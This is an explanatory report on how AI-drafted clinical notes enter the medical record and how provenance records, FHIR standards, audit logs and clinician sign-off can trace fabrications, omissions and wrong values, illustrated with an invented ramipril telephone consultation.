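# Traceability and human oversight of AI-generated clinical reports: provenance records, audit logs, consent and clinician sign-off

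## How an AI-generated report gets into the medical record

A medical record is the file that a hospital or doctor's practice keeps about a patient's health and care, including visit notes, test results, prescriptions, letters and reports. Most providers in richer countries keep it in an electronic health record system. Until recently, clinicians typed or dictated nearly all of its prose, but software built on large language models now writes many of the first drafts. An AI-generated clinical report is a document about a patient's care that an AI system wholly or partly drafted. Hospitals and regulators expect a clinician to check and sign the text before it counts as part of the record. Traceability means being able to work back from a sentence in the report to the evidence behind it, and to the people and software that handled it.

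Whoever treats the patient next relies on the record most. A doctor who has never met the patient learns from it which drugs the patient takes, at what dose, and what a colleague found last month. In the United States the note also supports the bill, because insurers pay for the work it documents. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at physicians' revenue and the claims insurers refuse. If the patient later complains or sues, lawyers and regulators read the note as evidence of what the clinician asked, found and advised. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) points out that note-taking also helps clinicians reason about a case, and that handing it to software might interfere with their decisions.

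### What AI drafts, and how often

The most familiar AI-generated report is the visit note. Software called an AI scribe records the consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Vendors and health services often call it an "ambient" scribe because it records in the background while doctor and patient talk. The same product usually also drafts referral letters and letters to the patient.

Other reports draw on different source evidence. A discharge summary tells the patient's own doctor what happened during a hospital stay, so a model has to condense days or weeks of notes and results. An imaging report is a written reading of a scan, so its evidence is the images. A quality report tells a regulator or payer whether the hospital gave the care that some standard requires. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) studied four systems in *A global log for medical AI*, including one for automated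 quality reporting on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their San Diego pilot logged 3,766 model calls for 60 patients, an average of more than 60 per patient, which suggests how much processing one short report can involve.

Demand for AI scribes comes from the amount of paperwork clinicians do. They spend up to half of their shifts at a computer and up to half of that time on documentation, according to research cited in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports a study of five academic medical centres in which scribes saved only a modest amount of documentation time, and clinicians who used them saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

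Adoption has still grown quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 30% of US physicians used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. Over the same period, the share using it for billing codes, charts or visit notes rose from 21% to 28%, and the share using it to summarize patients' charts rose from 12% to 28%. Doximity, an online network for physicians, found that 29% used voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes in January 2026, up from 20% in April 2025. The newest figure comes from a November survey reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), in which more than half of physicians used AI daily, but this includes uses beyond documentation, such as searching the medical literature.

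Figures for hospitals look higher still. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest health record system, had adopted an ambient AI tool by June 2025. The study counted a hospital if its parent health system had installed such a tool or was still installing one, so the figure measures access more than use. Use can be much lower. *Enterprise wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt University gave the tool to its whole enterprise at once, but scribes had contributed to only 20.1% of visit notes by the end of March 2025.

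Estimates of how many British general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes differ widely. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 GPs in September and October 2025 and found that 40% used one, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs from that August, found 14%. Use cannot have nearly tripled in a month or so. The two surveys recruited through different online panels, and Derksen and colleagues' sample was younger and more male than the GP workforce. Together, the surveys support only a rough estimate of between a seventh and two fifths of GPs.

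### From recording to record

*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper on the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes how the tool records the conversation with consent, a language model turns the recording into a formatted draft in the health record, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft. Each step can introduce its own errors.

**Capture.** The clinician tells the patient about the scribe and starts the recording, often on a phone or a desktop microphone. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe*, a compliance page for clinicians, explains that the software keeps capturing speech when the conversation turns to children or holidays, contrary to a common belief. Some products store the audio. Others transcribe in real time and keep no audio, so there is no recording to check if someone later disputes the note.

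Speech recognition software converts the audio to text, and some products label who said what. Accents, speech impairments and microphone position affect its accuracy. A wrongly transcribed dose looks the same as a correct one in the transcript, and the error carries into every later step.

A language model drafts the report from the transcript, a template and sometimes material from the patient's existing record, such as earlier results. It sorts the content under the usual headings of history, examination, assessment and plan. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether a product summarises the transcript directly ("extractive") or combines information into new text ("abstractive"). An extracted sentence is easy to trace to the transcript, whereas a newly composed one may draw on several passages or have no source there. The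 software may also propose billing or diagnostic codes, write letters and suggest follow-up tasks. All of this text remains a draft until a clinician signs it.

During review, the clinician reads the draft and corrects it. Strictly, verification means checking the draft against its source evidence, such as the transcript or the laboratory result. Comparing the draft with memory is a weaker check, and a reader of the finished note can't tell which check the clinician made.

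A clinician accepts an AI-generated draft into the medical record by signing it. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents from regulators, governments and health systems and found a recurrent pattern in which AI-generated text stays provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. Only 13 of the documents dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-generated clinical documentation. The rest were rules on areas such as privacy, professional conduct and medical devices. These rules apply together to a single note, but none covers its full path into the record.

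At filing, the system locks the note and sends codes and letters where they need to go. Derksen and colleagues found that only 55% of the current users they surveyed had a scribe that connected to their practice's computer system. Without a connection, someone has to copy the text across by hand, and NHS England warns that copying and pasting can introduce errors, including notes in the wrong record.

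Other clinicians read the signed note, insurers base payments on it, and later referral letters quote it. Increasingly, AI models process it too, since many physicians now use them to summarise charts. A mistake missed at sign-off then becomes source evidence for the next draft, and the clinician's signature makes it look verified.

### Who holds the data along the way

The care provider and the software vendor that sells the scribe both handle the material, and often so does a model provider whose language model the vendor runs or calls over the internet. Two laws set most of the terms between these organisations.

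The Privacy and Security Rules under HIPAA, a US law, govern health information held by care providers, insurers and their contractors. A scribe vendor normally takes on duties under these rules by signing a "business associate agreement" with the care provider.

The GDPR, the European Union's general law on personal data, gives health data special protection. The United Kingdom has its own version, the UK GDPR. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions.

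For scribes in individual care, NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* advises that the care organisation should be the controller and give the supplier clear instructions on storage and retention. The *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Template* from Accurx, whose scribe is popular with British GPs, likewise names Accurx as processor. But a supplier that decides for itself what to do with a significant part of the data may become a joint controller, with joint legal responsibility.

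The party that physically holds the data changes from step to step and is not necessarily the party legally responsible for it. The arrangement below is typical of an AI scribe that runs on outside servers, though products differ.

| Step | What now exists | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Audio recording | Care provider's device, then the vendor |
| Transcription | Transcript | Vendor, or its speech-recognition supplier |
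| Drafting | Instructions to the model, transcript, chart data, draft | Vendor and model provider |
| Review | Edited draft | Vendor's application or the care provider's record system |
| Sign-off | Signed report, with name and time | Care provider |
| Filing | Report, codes and letters | Care provider; the vendor may still have copies |
| Reuse | Copies, extracts and summaries | Other clinicians, insurers, the patient |

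In the early steps, the vendor and the model provider hold most of the evidence that would expose an error in the signed report, while the care provider ends up with the report. NHS England lists the lack of control over how externally hosted models handle data among the risks for buyers. UTHealth Houston considers it a red flag if a free scribe has no business associate agreement or if any vendor has no clear policy on retention and deletion.

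### Fabrications, omissions and wrong values

Drafts can contain different kinds of errors, which need different checks. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the GPs who used AI scribes reported errors often or always, but that figure combines mistakes that have little in common.

A **fabrication**, commonly called a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the source evidence. UTHealth Houston warns that the software can generate findings for an examination nobody performed. Such findings read naturally because phrases like "lungs clear" appear in thousands of ordinary notes.

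An **omission** is a clinically relevant fact that is in the source evidence but not in the report. For example, a patient mentions a past reaction to penicillin, but the note doesn't mention it. An omission leaves no wrong sentence to catch, so the reviewer must remember what is missing.

A **wrong value** is a fact in the source evidence that the draft misstates, such as a dose, a date, or the left knee instead of the right. The draft can also turn a yes into a no. Derksen and colleagues cite reports of scribes confusing "did" with "did not".

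Hallucinations are not always easy to distinguish from other errors. UTHealth Houston gives the example of a patient who remarks, "We've been exhausted with the kids lately", and whose note then records fatigue and increased stress at home. It calls this a hallucination because the patient never meant to report a symptom. The word "exhausted" is in the transcript, so a reviewer could trace the sentence to its source, but the sentence would still mislead the next doctor.

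### An invented consultation

The following case is invented. A patient who takes ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, talks to a doctor by telephone about a recent blood test. An AI scribe records the call, takes the test result from the laboratory system and drafts the note. During the call the patient gives the dose as 2.5 mg and mentions feeling dizzy. The draft contains:

- (a) potassium 5.8 mmol/L, which the software copied correctly from the laboratory system;
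- (b) ramipril 5 mg, where the patient said 2.5 mg;
- (c) "no ankle swelling on examination", although no examination was possible;
- (d) nothing about the dizziness;
- (e) "patient consented to recording".

A potassium level of 5.8 is above the normal range, and ramipril can raise it. The patient already takes 2.5 mg, so a colleague who halved the dose in the signed note would leave the actual dose unchanged, and one who renewed the prescription from the note would double it. Dizziness can mean that the drug is lowering blood pressure too far, but the note doesn't mention the dizziness. Swollen ankles can be a sign of heart failure, but nobody checked for them, so the reassurance in (c) is unfounded.

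A reader can't tell from the draft which details are wrong or how an error arose. The correct potassium and the wrong dose appear in the same type and are worded with equal certainty. The scribe may have transcribed the patient incorrectly, or the model may have taken 5 mg from an old medication list, and the draft would look the same either way. The consent statement is just as hard to judge. UTHealth Houston recommends including a standard consent sentence in the note, but a reader can't tell whether a template inserted it automatically or it records what the patient said.

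Before signing, the doctor would want to know where the 5 mg in the note came from. A provenance record should show this, because it links a statement or value to its source evidence and to the steps that produced it. The audit log, a time-stamped record of what people and systems did, should show what happened between the call and the note, including which model ran and who changed what. Sign-off establishes who accepts the note, including the ankle examination that never took place. Consent concerns who agreed to the recording and exactly what they agreed to. The recording is also the best evidence that the patient said 2.5 mg, so it needs a retention schedule, a written rule on how long to keep each kind of record and what happens to it afterwards.

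## Provenance: linking each statement and value to its source

Provenance is information about where something came from and how it reached its present form. For the wrong ramipril dose in the invented telephone call (5 mg instead of 2.5 mg), provenance consists of the evidence behind the figure and what the software did with that evidence.

Citations, explanations and audit logs overlap with provenance but cannot replace it. A citation names a source for a statement, such as "telephone call, 11 March", whether or not the software took the statement from there. An explanation gives reasons for a statement. If the doctor asked why the model wrote 5 mg, the explanation might be that 5 mg is a common dose of ramipril, which is true but may have had nothing to do with this note. An audit log lists events in chronological order: the scribe opened the medication list at 14:10, the model finished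 the draft at 14:12, and the doctor opened it at 14:15. The doctor could learn from the log that the software had read an old medication list, but not that the 5 mg came from it. A provenance record links the 5 mg to the specific entry in that list, or the line of the transcript, that it came from.

Developers also use "provenance" to mean the data and training that produced a model. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes documentation that would let a reviewer identify which version of a dataset went into a model. This may help a hospital choose a product, but a reviewer can't use it to trace a particular dose in a note to its source.

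### Entities, activities and agents

A common way to describe provenance is PROV, a model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web. It has three basic concepts:

- An **entity** is a thing, physical or digital, such as a recording, a laboratory result or a note.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. Transcription is an activity.
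- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Tracing a value to its source relies mainly on two relations, which record that an activity used an entity or generated one. In the telephone call, transcription used the recording and generated the transcript, and drafting used the transcript and generated the note. To find where the dose came from, a reader follows these relations backwards from the note and finds an agent at each step, such as the speech recognition software.

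Many health record systems exchange data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, has adapted PROV for it. FHIR divides health data into "resources", such as one laboratory result or one care plan. HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines a resource that records how other resources came about. Its main fields are the target (the data an activity created or changed), the activity and its time, the agents, and the entities used. Each record covers a single activity, so transcription, drafting and later correction each need their own record.

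Few of these fields are required. A valid record must name its target and at least one agent, but it need not list any source. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise notes with FHIR provenance even if the records showed only that "Scribe 4.2" had produced the notes. A record can also refer to sources that the reader cannot open, as long as the reference identifies them unambiguously. A reference to a recording may therefore remain after the provider deletes the audio.

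FHIR has a separate resource, AuditEvent, for audit logs. HL7 acknowledges that it overlaps with the Provenance resource, but roughly distinguishes them by using Provenance for the creation and updating of data and AuditEvent for its use and everything else. If a colleague reads the signed note next month, that event belongs in the audit log because reading the note does not change where the dose came from.

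### HL7's work on marking AI-produced data

The general Provenance resource has no dedicated fields for language models, prompts or AI-written text. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in preparation, addresses this with two levels of marking.

At the basic level, the system that produces the data adds the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") to every resource that AI has influenced. The code does not show which model was involved, how much it wrote or whether a clinician checked the result. A note with one AI-written sentence carries the same code as a note written entirely by AI, unless the producer also marks the individual elements.

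The other level is a full provenance record that can identify the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data the model received and the people who reviewed its output. An example in the guide lists an AI system as author and a human as verifier. Because this level is optional, the guide warns that systems receiving the data should not take a missing provenance record to mean that no AI was involved.

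Tracing AI-generated text depends on honest and well-informed labelling at the start. HL7 treats the label as a declaration by the system that produced the data, and its guide offers no method for detecting AI text. Derksen and colleagues found that many AI scribes in British general practice have no connection to the practice's computer system. When a doctor copies text across by hand, the receiving system may have no way to identify it as AI-generated.

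The guide has no official final version yet. HL7 put a version to ballot in January 2026, and in August the project was still working through the comments, according to *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a summary by the software company Health Samurai of a meeting it hosted. Producers could then choose between the label and the provenance record, though opinion was moving towards a compulsory label. The working build of November 2026 makes the label compulsory, but HL7 still describes this build as "not an authorized publication". For now, hospitals can ask vendors to follow only a draft.

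At the August meeting, Malte Sussdorff described a system that already runs in two German practices with about ten doctors. It transcribes speech, replaces identifying details and has a language model suggest structured entries. Once the doctor approves the entries, the system saves them with a provenance record. Sussdorff was also building a display that puts an "AI assisted" tag beside each field AI has contributed to and opens the provenance record on a click. Health Samurai reports no figures on errors caught or time saved in the two practices, so this is evidence that such a system can run in ordinary care, but not yet that it helps.

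The guide still has a gap on chains of models, which matters because an AI scribe is usually such a chain. Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, pointed out at the meeting that each model in a chain would need its own provenance record. Sussdorff's team already does this by saving the transcript as a separate item with its own record. With one record for the whole chain, the doctor in the ramipril case could not tell whether the dose error came from the speech recognition or the language model.

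### Document, sentence or value

Provenance can describe a whole document, a sentence or a single value. A record for a whole document might show that a particular AI scribe drafted the note from the call of 11 March and the patient's laboratory results. Such a record is easy to produce and useful for finding every note that a faulty model drafted. It is nearly useless for checking a ramipril dose in the note, because the doctor would have to go through the whole call and the whole chart.

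Linking each sentence to a source passage leaves the reader less to search, but one sentence can draw on several sources. For example, if "Potassium 5.8 mmol/L on ramipril 5 mg" links only to the laboratory result, a reader who sees 5.8 there may assume the ramipril dose is confirmed too. Avoiding this requires a separate link for each value.

A FHIR provenance record can point to part of a resource. In the example from HL7's guide, AI supplied the interpretation of a laboratory result, so the provenance record targets that element alone. For the invented patient, this would separate the laboratory's value of 5.8 from the model's comment that the value is high. However, the pointer identifies a whole field, so if the field contains a paragraph, the software needs another way to mark a single dose within it.

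The table sets out a full record for the potassium value. The identifiers, dates and product names are invented.

| Detail | Entry for the potassium value | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Value described | "5.8 mmol/L" in the results section of note N-204, version 1 | Target, with a path to the element |
| Source identifier | Laboratory result L-5517, final version | Entity, with the role "quotation" |
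| Value and unit at the source | 5.8 mmol/L | The laboratory result itself |
| Time of the blood sample | 9 March, 08:40 | The laboratory result itself |
| Time of copying | 11 March, 14:11 | Time of the activity |
| Transformation | Copied without conversion or rounding | Activity |
| Software and model version | Scribe 4.2, language model M-7 | Agent (device) |
| Reviewer | Empty until someone compares the value with the laboratory result | Agent (verifier) |

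The record needs both times because a potassium result from last year, copied today, would otherwise look new. It needs the unit and the transformation so that a reader who sees a blood glucose of 10 mmol/L in the report and 180 mg/dL at the source can tell that the software converted the value. The version of the laboratory result matters because laboratories sometimes correct results after releasing them. If M-7 later turns out to be faulty, a hospital can use the model version to find every value it handled, which is one of the uses that HL7's project is meant to support.

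Such detail takes storage and effort. Sam Schifman, an engineer at Red Hat who also works on the guide, argued at the August meeting that links to exact source passages belong in the provenance record, because they would otherwise bloat the clinical data for every recipient. The quality reports in Noori and colleagues' pilot took dozens of model calls per patient, so a value-level record for a similar report would also have to identify which call produced each value.

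### Attaching links afterwards or fixing the evidence first

One way to build these links is to let the model write the note, then search the source evidence for a passage to attach to each statement. This suits existing products because the drafting step doesn't change. But the search nearly always finds a similar passage, even if it doesn't support the statement. If the model fabricated "no ankle swelling on examination", the search might return the doctor's question about swelling, and the fabricated finding would then have a link.

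The alternative is to settle the evidence before any prose exists. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, built and tested a system of this type, which they call claim-locked reporting. It starts from results that other software has already computed and works as follows:

1. A program turns the results into a ledger of claims. Each entry contains a claim, pointers to its evidence, its numbers, its direction (such as "increased" or "decreased") and the strongest wording the report may use. If a required pointer leads nowhere, the program does not create the claim.
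2. A second program compares each claim with a list of known risks. Depending on what it finds, a third can weaken the permitted wording or bar the claim altogether, but it can never strengthen the wording.
3. A fixed template prints the numbers directly from the ledger.
4. The language model writes only the connecting sentences, under the restrictions from step 2.

One example compares brain scans of people with and without obesity. The first analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between the groups, but only 8 remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index. A model that writes freely could report the 10,041 as an effect of obesity, which would be misleading even though the number is correct and correctly sourced. The ledger puts both numbers into one claim and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

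For the telephone call, the ledger would contain the potassium value with its laboratory identifier. It should never contain "No ankle swelling on examination", because there is no examination finding to link that statement to.

Fan and colleagues generated reports repeatedly from the same evidence and measured how far the numbers agreed between runs:

J = (numbers that appear in both reports) ÷ (numbers that appear in either report)

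If one run gives a potassium of 5.8 and a dose of 5, and another gives 5.8 and 2.5, the reports share one of three distinct numbers, so J is one third. The most informative comparison is with a "hybrid template", in which the model picks the numbers and a fixed template prints them. The table also includes free writing and a method that checks the text against the evidence after writing it.

| Method | Agreement between runs, brain scans | Agreement between runs, drug trials | Trial reports with the result reversed |
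|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 74.7% | 12.0% |
| Write, then check | 15.2% | 74.8% | 10.1% |
| Hybrid template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

For the last column, reviewers read 120 trial reports per method and judged whether each preserved the direction of the result. The percentages exclude a few reports with no clear direction. Claim-locked reporting preserved the direction in 116 reports and reversed it in none. It took a median of 77 seconds per brain-scan report, compared with 295 seconds for writing and then checking.

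These results are strong evidence that software can carry settled facts into prose without changing them. The facts themselves may still be wrong, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a report can be "reproducibly incorrect". All the methods received the direction of each trial result as part of their input, so the zero in the last column reflects faithful copying rather than correct reading of a trial. The measure of agreement also treated numbers within 5% of each other as equal, so potassium values of 5.8 and 5.6 would have counted as the same. The trial test excluded findings of no significant difference, which are the trial findings most similar to a clinical negative such as "no ankle swelling".

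The larger obstacle for AI scribes is that software must first extract the facts from speech, and the extraction can fail. Zaitseva, Ochotnicky and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis*, tested a system that takes a patient's history before the appointment and stores it as structured data. A second step then writes the medical record from that data. In 100 simulated cases, 87 histories matched the reference fully. The rest had 58 discrepancies in individual fields, 28 of medium severity and none of high severity. That is a good result for an early prototype, but if one of those fields held a dose, a locked report would reproduce the wrong dose every time.

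### Four levels of traceability

The term "provenance gap" comes from *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) and refers to the difference between how much relevant clinical content an AI system's answer covers and how much of it a reader can reliably trace to evidence. The study covers medical literature, not patient notes, but its four levels carry over fairly well. The right-hand column below applies them to the ramipril dose.

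| Level | Ahmed and colleagues' description | Equivalent in a visit note |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No citation | "Ramipril 5 mg" and nothing else |
| 1 | A web address or passage, without a stable identifier for each claim | "Source: telephone call" |
| 2 | Identified sources, but a fresh search may return different ones | A link to a transcript line that may change when the software runs again |
| 3 | Each claim has a checked identifier, a grade for the strength of the evidence and a place in time | A stored link to one line, with its time and whether the patient, the doctor or an old list supplied the dose |

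To measure the gap, the researchers gave language models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases and looked up every PubMed number in the answers. Each paper in PubMed, a database of medical papers, has its own number. No model produced a relevant citation when the prompt didn't request any. When the prompt required a citation for every claim, the best model gave 577 different numbers. Of these, 88 (15.3%) belonged to relevant papers, 455 belonged to real papers in unrelated fields, and 34 did not exist.

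Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, which cited from memory. An AI scribe works from the transcript, so its links should be far more accurate. The type of error still matters for notes, because most of the bad citations linked to real documents, and a reader who only checks that a link works would have accepted them.

The researchers' own system draws on a database of medical facts, each linked to a paper, and all 203 of its citations were relevant. They describe its answers as fully verifiable, but only 37% of claims had a citation in the text. They count the rest as traceable because the system stores the evidence it gave the model for each scenario. That evidence came from an average of 199 papers, so a doctor who doubts an uncited claim would have to search them without knowing which ones support it.

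A cited paper can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. In a check of 200 claims against the abstracts of their cited papers, Ahmed and colleagues report 99% agreement, meaning that the abstract did not contradict the claim. The abstract directly supported the claim in only 53% of cases. In nearly all the others, it was on the right topic but did not state the point, though the full paper may have done so. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and also judged whether the abstracts supported them.

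They also estimate that their system's links would cut the time needed to check an answer by 50–64%. One answer contains about 28 claims and would take some 70 minutes to check by hand, so checking would still take 25 to 35 minutes, well beyond the 15-minute consultation they use for comparison. They calculated this saving rather than timing clinicians at work. Checking a note against a transcript should also be quicker than checking a claim against a scientific paper, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much time source-linked notes would save.

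### Cited sources and influential sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a version for clinical advice that would log the question, the retrieved passages and the answer. It would also log every change to the document collection, so that an auditor could later reconstruct which guideline was current when the system gave its answer. The paper describes a design and reports no prototype or data.

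A log of this sort would show what the model received. It would not show what the model relied on, and the citations in the answer are not a dependable guide either. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, measured reliance by taking documents away. Their system answers a question from ten retrieved documents, removes one, answers again and repeats this for each document. If the answer or its citations change, the missing document had some influence. The influence score is

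0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the cited sources)

where each change runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

In one reported example, a model correctly answered a general-knowledge question about whether two film directors had the same nationality, and it cited the two right documents. However, only one of those documents met the threshold for influence, as did seven documents that the model did not cite.

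This example is weaker than it looks. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so no document can have scored below about 0.65. Removing even the supposedly weak source changed most of the answer's wording. The system also set a relative threshold, at or above the median score for that question. In addition, changing the wording does not necessarily change the meaning. The researchers ran their system on 7,405 questions but turned this measurement off for the full run because it needs eleven answers per question instead of one. How often citations and influence differ therefore remains unknown.

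The method would suit the ramipril case well. Suppose the note cites the transcript for the 5 mg dose, but the model had also received an old medication list. The vendor could remove the list and draft the note again several times. If the dose repeatedly changed to 2.5 mg, the list probably caused the error, even though the note cited the transcript. This would be too expensive for every sentence of every note, but reasonable when investigating a serious mistake.

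### Hard cases

Suppose the draft also included a calculated value, such as a 0.7 rise in potassium since January. No source contains the number 0.7, so the record has to list the January result (5.1), the March result (5.8) and the subtraction for the doctor to check it. For a kidney function estimate, the record would also need the formula and its version, because different formulas give different answers from the same blood test.

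Evidence for a negative finding is often a single "no", which is meaningless without the question before it, so the link has to cover both. It also has to preserve who established the finding. If a patient tells the doctor by telephone that their ankles are not swollen, the transcript supports "patient reports no ankle swelling" but not "no ankle swelling on examination".

Suppose a patient says, "I take five, no, sorry, two and a half." A program that searches the transcript for the dose will find "five" and link to it, so the patient's own words will appear to support the wrong value. To avoid this, the software must link to the whole exchange and treat the later statement as replacing the earlier one. Corrections can come minutes later, such as when the patient fetches the packet and reads the label.

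A cited passage may not support the statement linked to it. Automatic checks often miss this because they compare words and numbers, which can match even when the meaning is reversed. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a trial found a decrease and the report stated the opposite, but a common checking method gave the report a perfect score because its numbers appeared in the source. A checker needs access to the source itself, and asking a second model for its opinion may not help. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, three models rated the verifiability of answers without real citations at 4.34 out of 5, compared with 4.59 for answers with verified citations. After the models received a report on which citations were real and relevant, their rating for the answers without real citations fell to 1.38.

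A link can correctly identify the source of a statement even when the source is wrong, as when a medication list still shows last year's dose. Ahmed and colleagues tested something similar by planting 15 false statements in their system's evidence. The model gave the correct facts in 12 cases, mixed true and false in one, and repeated the false evidence in two, both concerning treatment. One of those two answers stated that corticosteroids harm patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, although they are standard treatment. The researchers stress that all 15 errors remained traceable to a source. A reader would still have to know or suspect that the source was wrong, because a link to a false statement looks like any other link.

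Links from the note to the transcript can't reveal that the patient's dizziness was left out, because the note has no sentence about it to link. Software could instead list the parts of the transcript that no sentence in the note draws on. That list would include the dizziness, but also the greetings and holiday plans, so a person or another program would have to pick out what matters clinically. A ledger of claims extracted from the transcript helps only partly. A program can check that every claim in the ledger reached the note, but it won't detect the omission if the extraction step also missed the dizziness.

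### Does a link for every value mean that errors will be found?

Vendors and buyers may be tempted by a simple argument: every value has a link to its source, so errors will be found. It depends on five premises:

1. Every statement that could be wrong has a link.
2. The link leads to evidence that can confirm or refute the statement.
3. That evidence is itself correct and up to date.
4. The reader opens the link.
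5. The reader can see what is missing from the report.

The table applies the first three premises and the last to the draft of the telephone call, assuming the scribe attaches links. The ramipril dose appears three times because the result depends on how the error arose.

| Item in the draft | What the reader would find | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Potassium 5.8 mmol/L | Laboratory result of 5.8 | None, and the value is correct |
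| (b) Ramipril 5 mg, misheard by the speech recognition | Transcript with "5 mg" | 3 |
| (b) Ramipril 5 mg, copied from an old list | Medication list with 5 mg | 3 |
| (b) Ramipril 5 mg, miswritten by the language model | Transcript with "2.5 mg" | None |
| (c) "No ankle swelling on examination" | No link, or a passage about something else | 1 or 2 |
| (d) Dizziness left out | Nothing | 5 |
| (e) "Patient consented to recording" | Possibly only the template that inserted the sentence | 2 |

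A link to the immediate source directly exposes the wrong dose in only one of the three versions. If the speech recognition misheard the patient, the doctor has to go back a step further and listen to the recording, which is possible only if it still exists. If the dose came from an old list, the list's date might raise suspicion, but only if the link shows it.

The ankle examination shows why linking only values isn't enough. A scribe that links only doses and results would skip "No ankle swelling" because it contains no number. If the scribe links every statement and visibly marks those for which it finds no evidence, the doctor gets a useful warning. This works only if the scribe leaves a statement unlinked when the best passage it finds is a poor match.

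Premise 4 depends on the reader. A trainee neurologist in Ahmed and colleagues' study marked answers down for citing facts that specialists already know, which suggests that clinicians will not open every link. Faizan and Alharthi also warn that people may take a detailed trail of sources as proof that the answer is correct. In the telephone case, the doctor has most reason to open the link for the potassium value, which is abnormal but correct. The ramipril dose of 5 mg looks ordinary, so the doctor has no such reason to check it, although the patient said 2.5 mg. A scribe could reduce this problem by displaying the patient's own words beside every drug dose, so that the doctor sees both figures without opening a link.

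## Audit logs: recording what the system and its users did

Suppose the doctor in the invented consultation signs the draft unchanged. Three weeks later, a colleague renews the ramipril prescription from the note at 5 mg instead of the 2.5 mg the patient takes. The patient's blood pressure drops, and they faint and break a wrist. The practice now has to find out how the wrong dose reached the prescription and whether other patients are at risk. It needs an audit log to do this, a term that can mean three different records.

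### Access log, version history and AI event record

An **access log** lists who opened which part of a patient's record and when, and is traditionally used to catch staff who look at records without a good reason. A **version history** keeps each version of a document and records who made each change. An **AI event record** lists the model version, inputs, output and user for a single use of a model.

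| Question after the injury | Access log | Version history | AI event record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the colleague open the note before renewing the prescription? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the draft already contain 5 mg, or did the doctor type it? | No | Yes, if it includes the unsigned draft | Yes |
| Which model wrote the dose, and from what material? | No | No | Yes |
| Which other notes did the same model version draft? | No | No | Yes |
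| Did the doctor open the transcript before signing? | Yes, if it covers transcripts | No | No |
| Did the doctor compare the dose with the transcript? | No | No | No |

The second question matters a great deal to the doctor. If the record system saves a note only once the doctor signs it, the earliest saved version already has the wrong dose under the doctor's name. The practice then could not tell whether the doctor made the error or missed the scribe's error, unless the AI event record had kept the model's output.

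The record of AI events is the one a practice is least likely to have. The audit logs of health record systems do not capture the use of AI models, according to Noori and colleagues, and no widely adopted standard exists for recording it. If a vendor keeps AI event records, they are usually on its own servers, while the access log and version history are at the practice. Someone has to join them up, which is easy if they share an identifier. Otherwise, staff must match entries by time, which is unreliable if the two systems' clocks disagree or the doctor had several drafts open.

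### What the law requires in a log

The HIPAA Security Rule requires audit logs but does not specify their contents. Its audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires care providers and their scribe vendors to have hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, confirms that the Rule does not identify what information to collect or how often to review it, so each organisation has to work this out from its own risk analysis. A companion provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires regular review of audit logs and access reports but sets no interval.

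The guidance's examples include log-on attempts, the files a user opens, and the creation, reading, editing and deletion of records. A practice that logged all of these would still not know which model wrote "ramipril 5 mg" in a note. Whether HIPAA requires it to know is arguable. A model that drafts a note is plainly active in a system that uses health information, but the guidance dates from 2017 and does not mention AI.

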